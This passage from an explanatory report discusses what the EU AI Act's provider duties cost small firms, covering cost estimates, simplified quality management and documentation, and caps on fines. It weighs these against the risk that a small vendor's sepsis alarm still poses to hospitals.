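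The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of tech regulation, used such figures in 2021 to warn that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. Researchers involved in the Commission's study objected that most of this cost was for a new quality system, which many firms in regulated markets already have. The objection is right for the maker of the sepsis alarm but applies much less to a start-up that sells hiring software, because nobody required quality systems in that industry before. All these estimates predate the standards.

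The Act lets providers scale their quality management to their size, as long as they keep the rigour it requires, and the smallest firms may meet some of the quality management requirements in a simplified way. Small and medium-sized firms may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the amendments extend simpler documentation to small mid-caps. A large company that breaches its duties as a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company the limit is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000. EN 18286 was drafted without separate requirements for small firms, although Smith reports that the drafters tried to avoid anything unsuitable for them.

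Consumer and digital-rights groups worry that simplification will weaken protection, and a vendor's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. A company of ten people could sell the sepsis alarm to 100 hospitals like this one, where it would miss 7,300 cases a year in total even at the claimed sensitivity. A shorter form does no damage if it only shortens the description of the vendor's organisation, but the hospital still needs to know which patients the vendor tested the alarm on, how many cases it missed and how old the laboratory results were. Public money could reduce the cost of that evidence more safely than a shorter form could, for instance by paying for a shared set of patient records that any small vendor can use to have its alarm tested.
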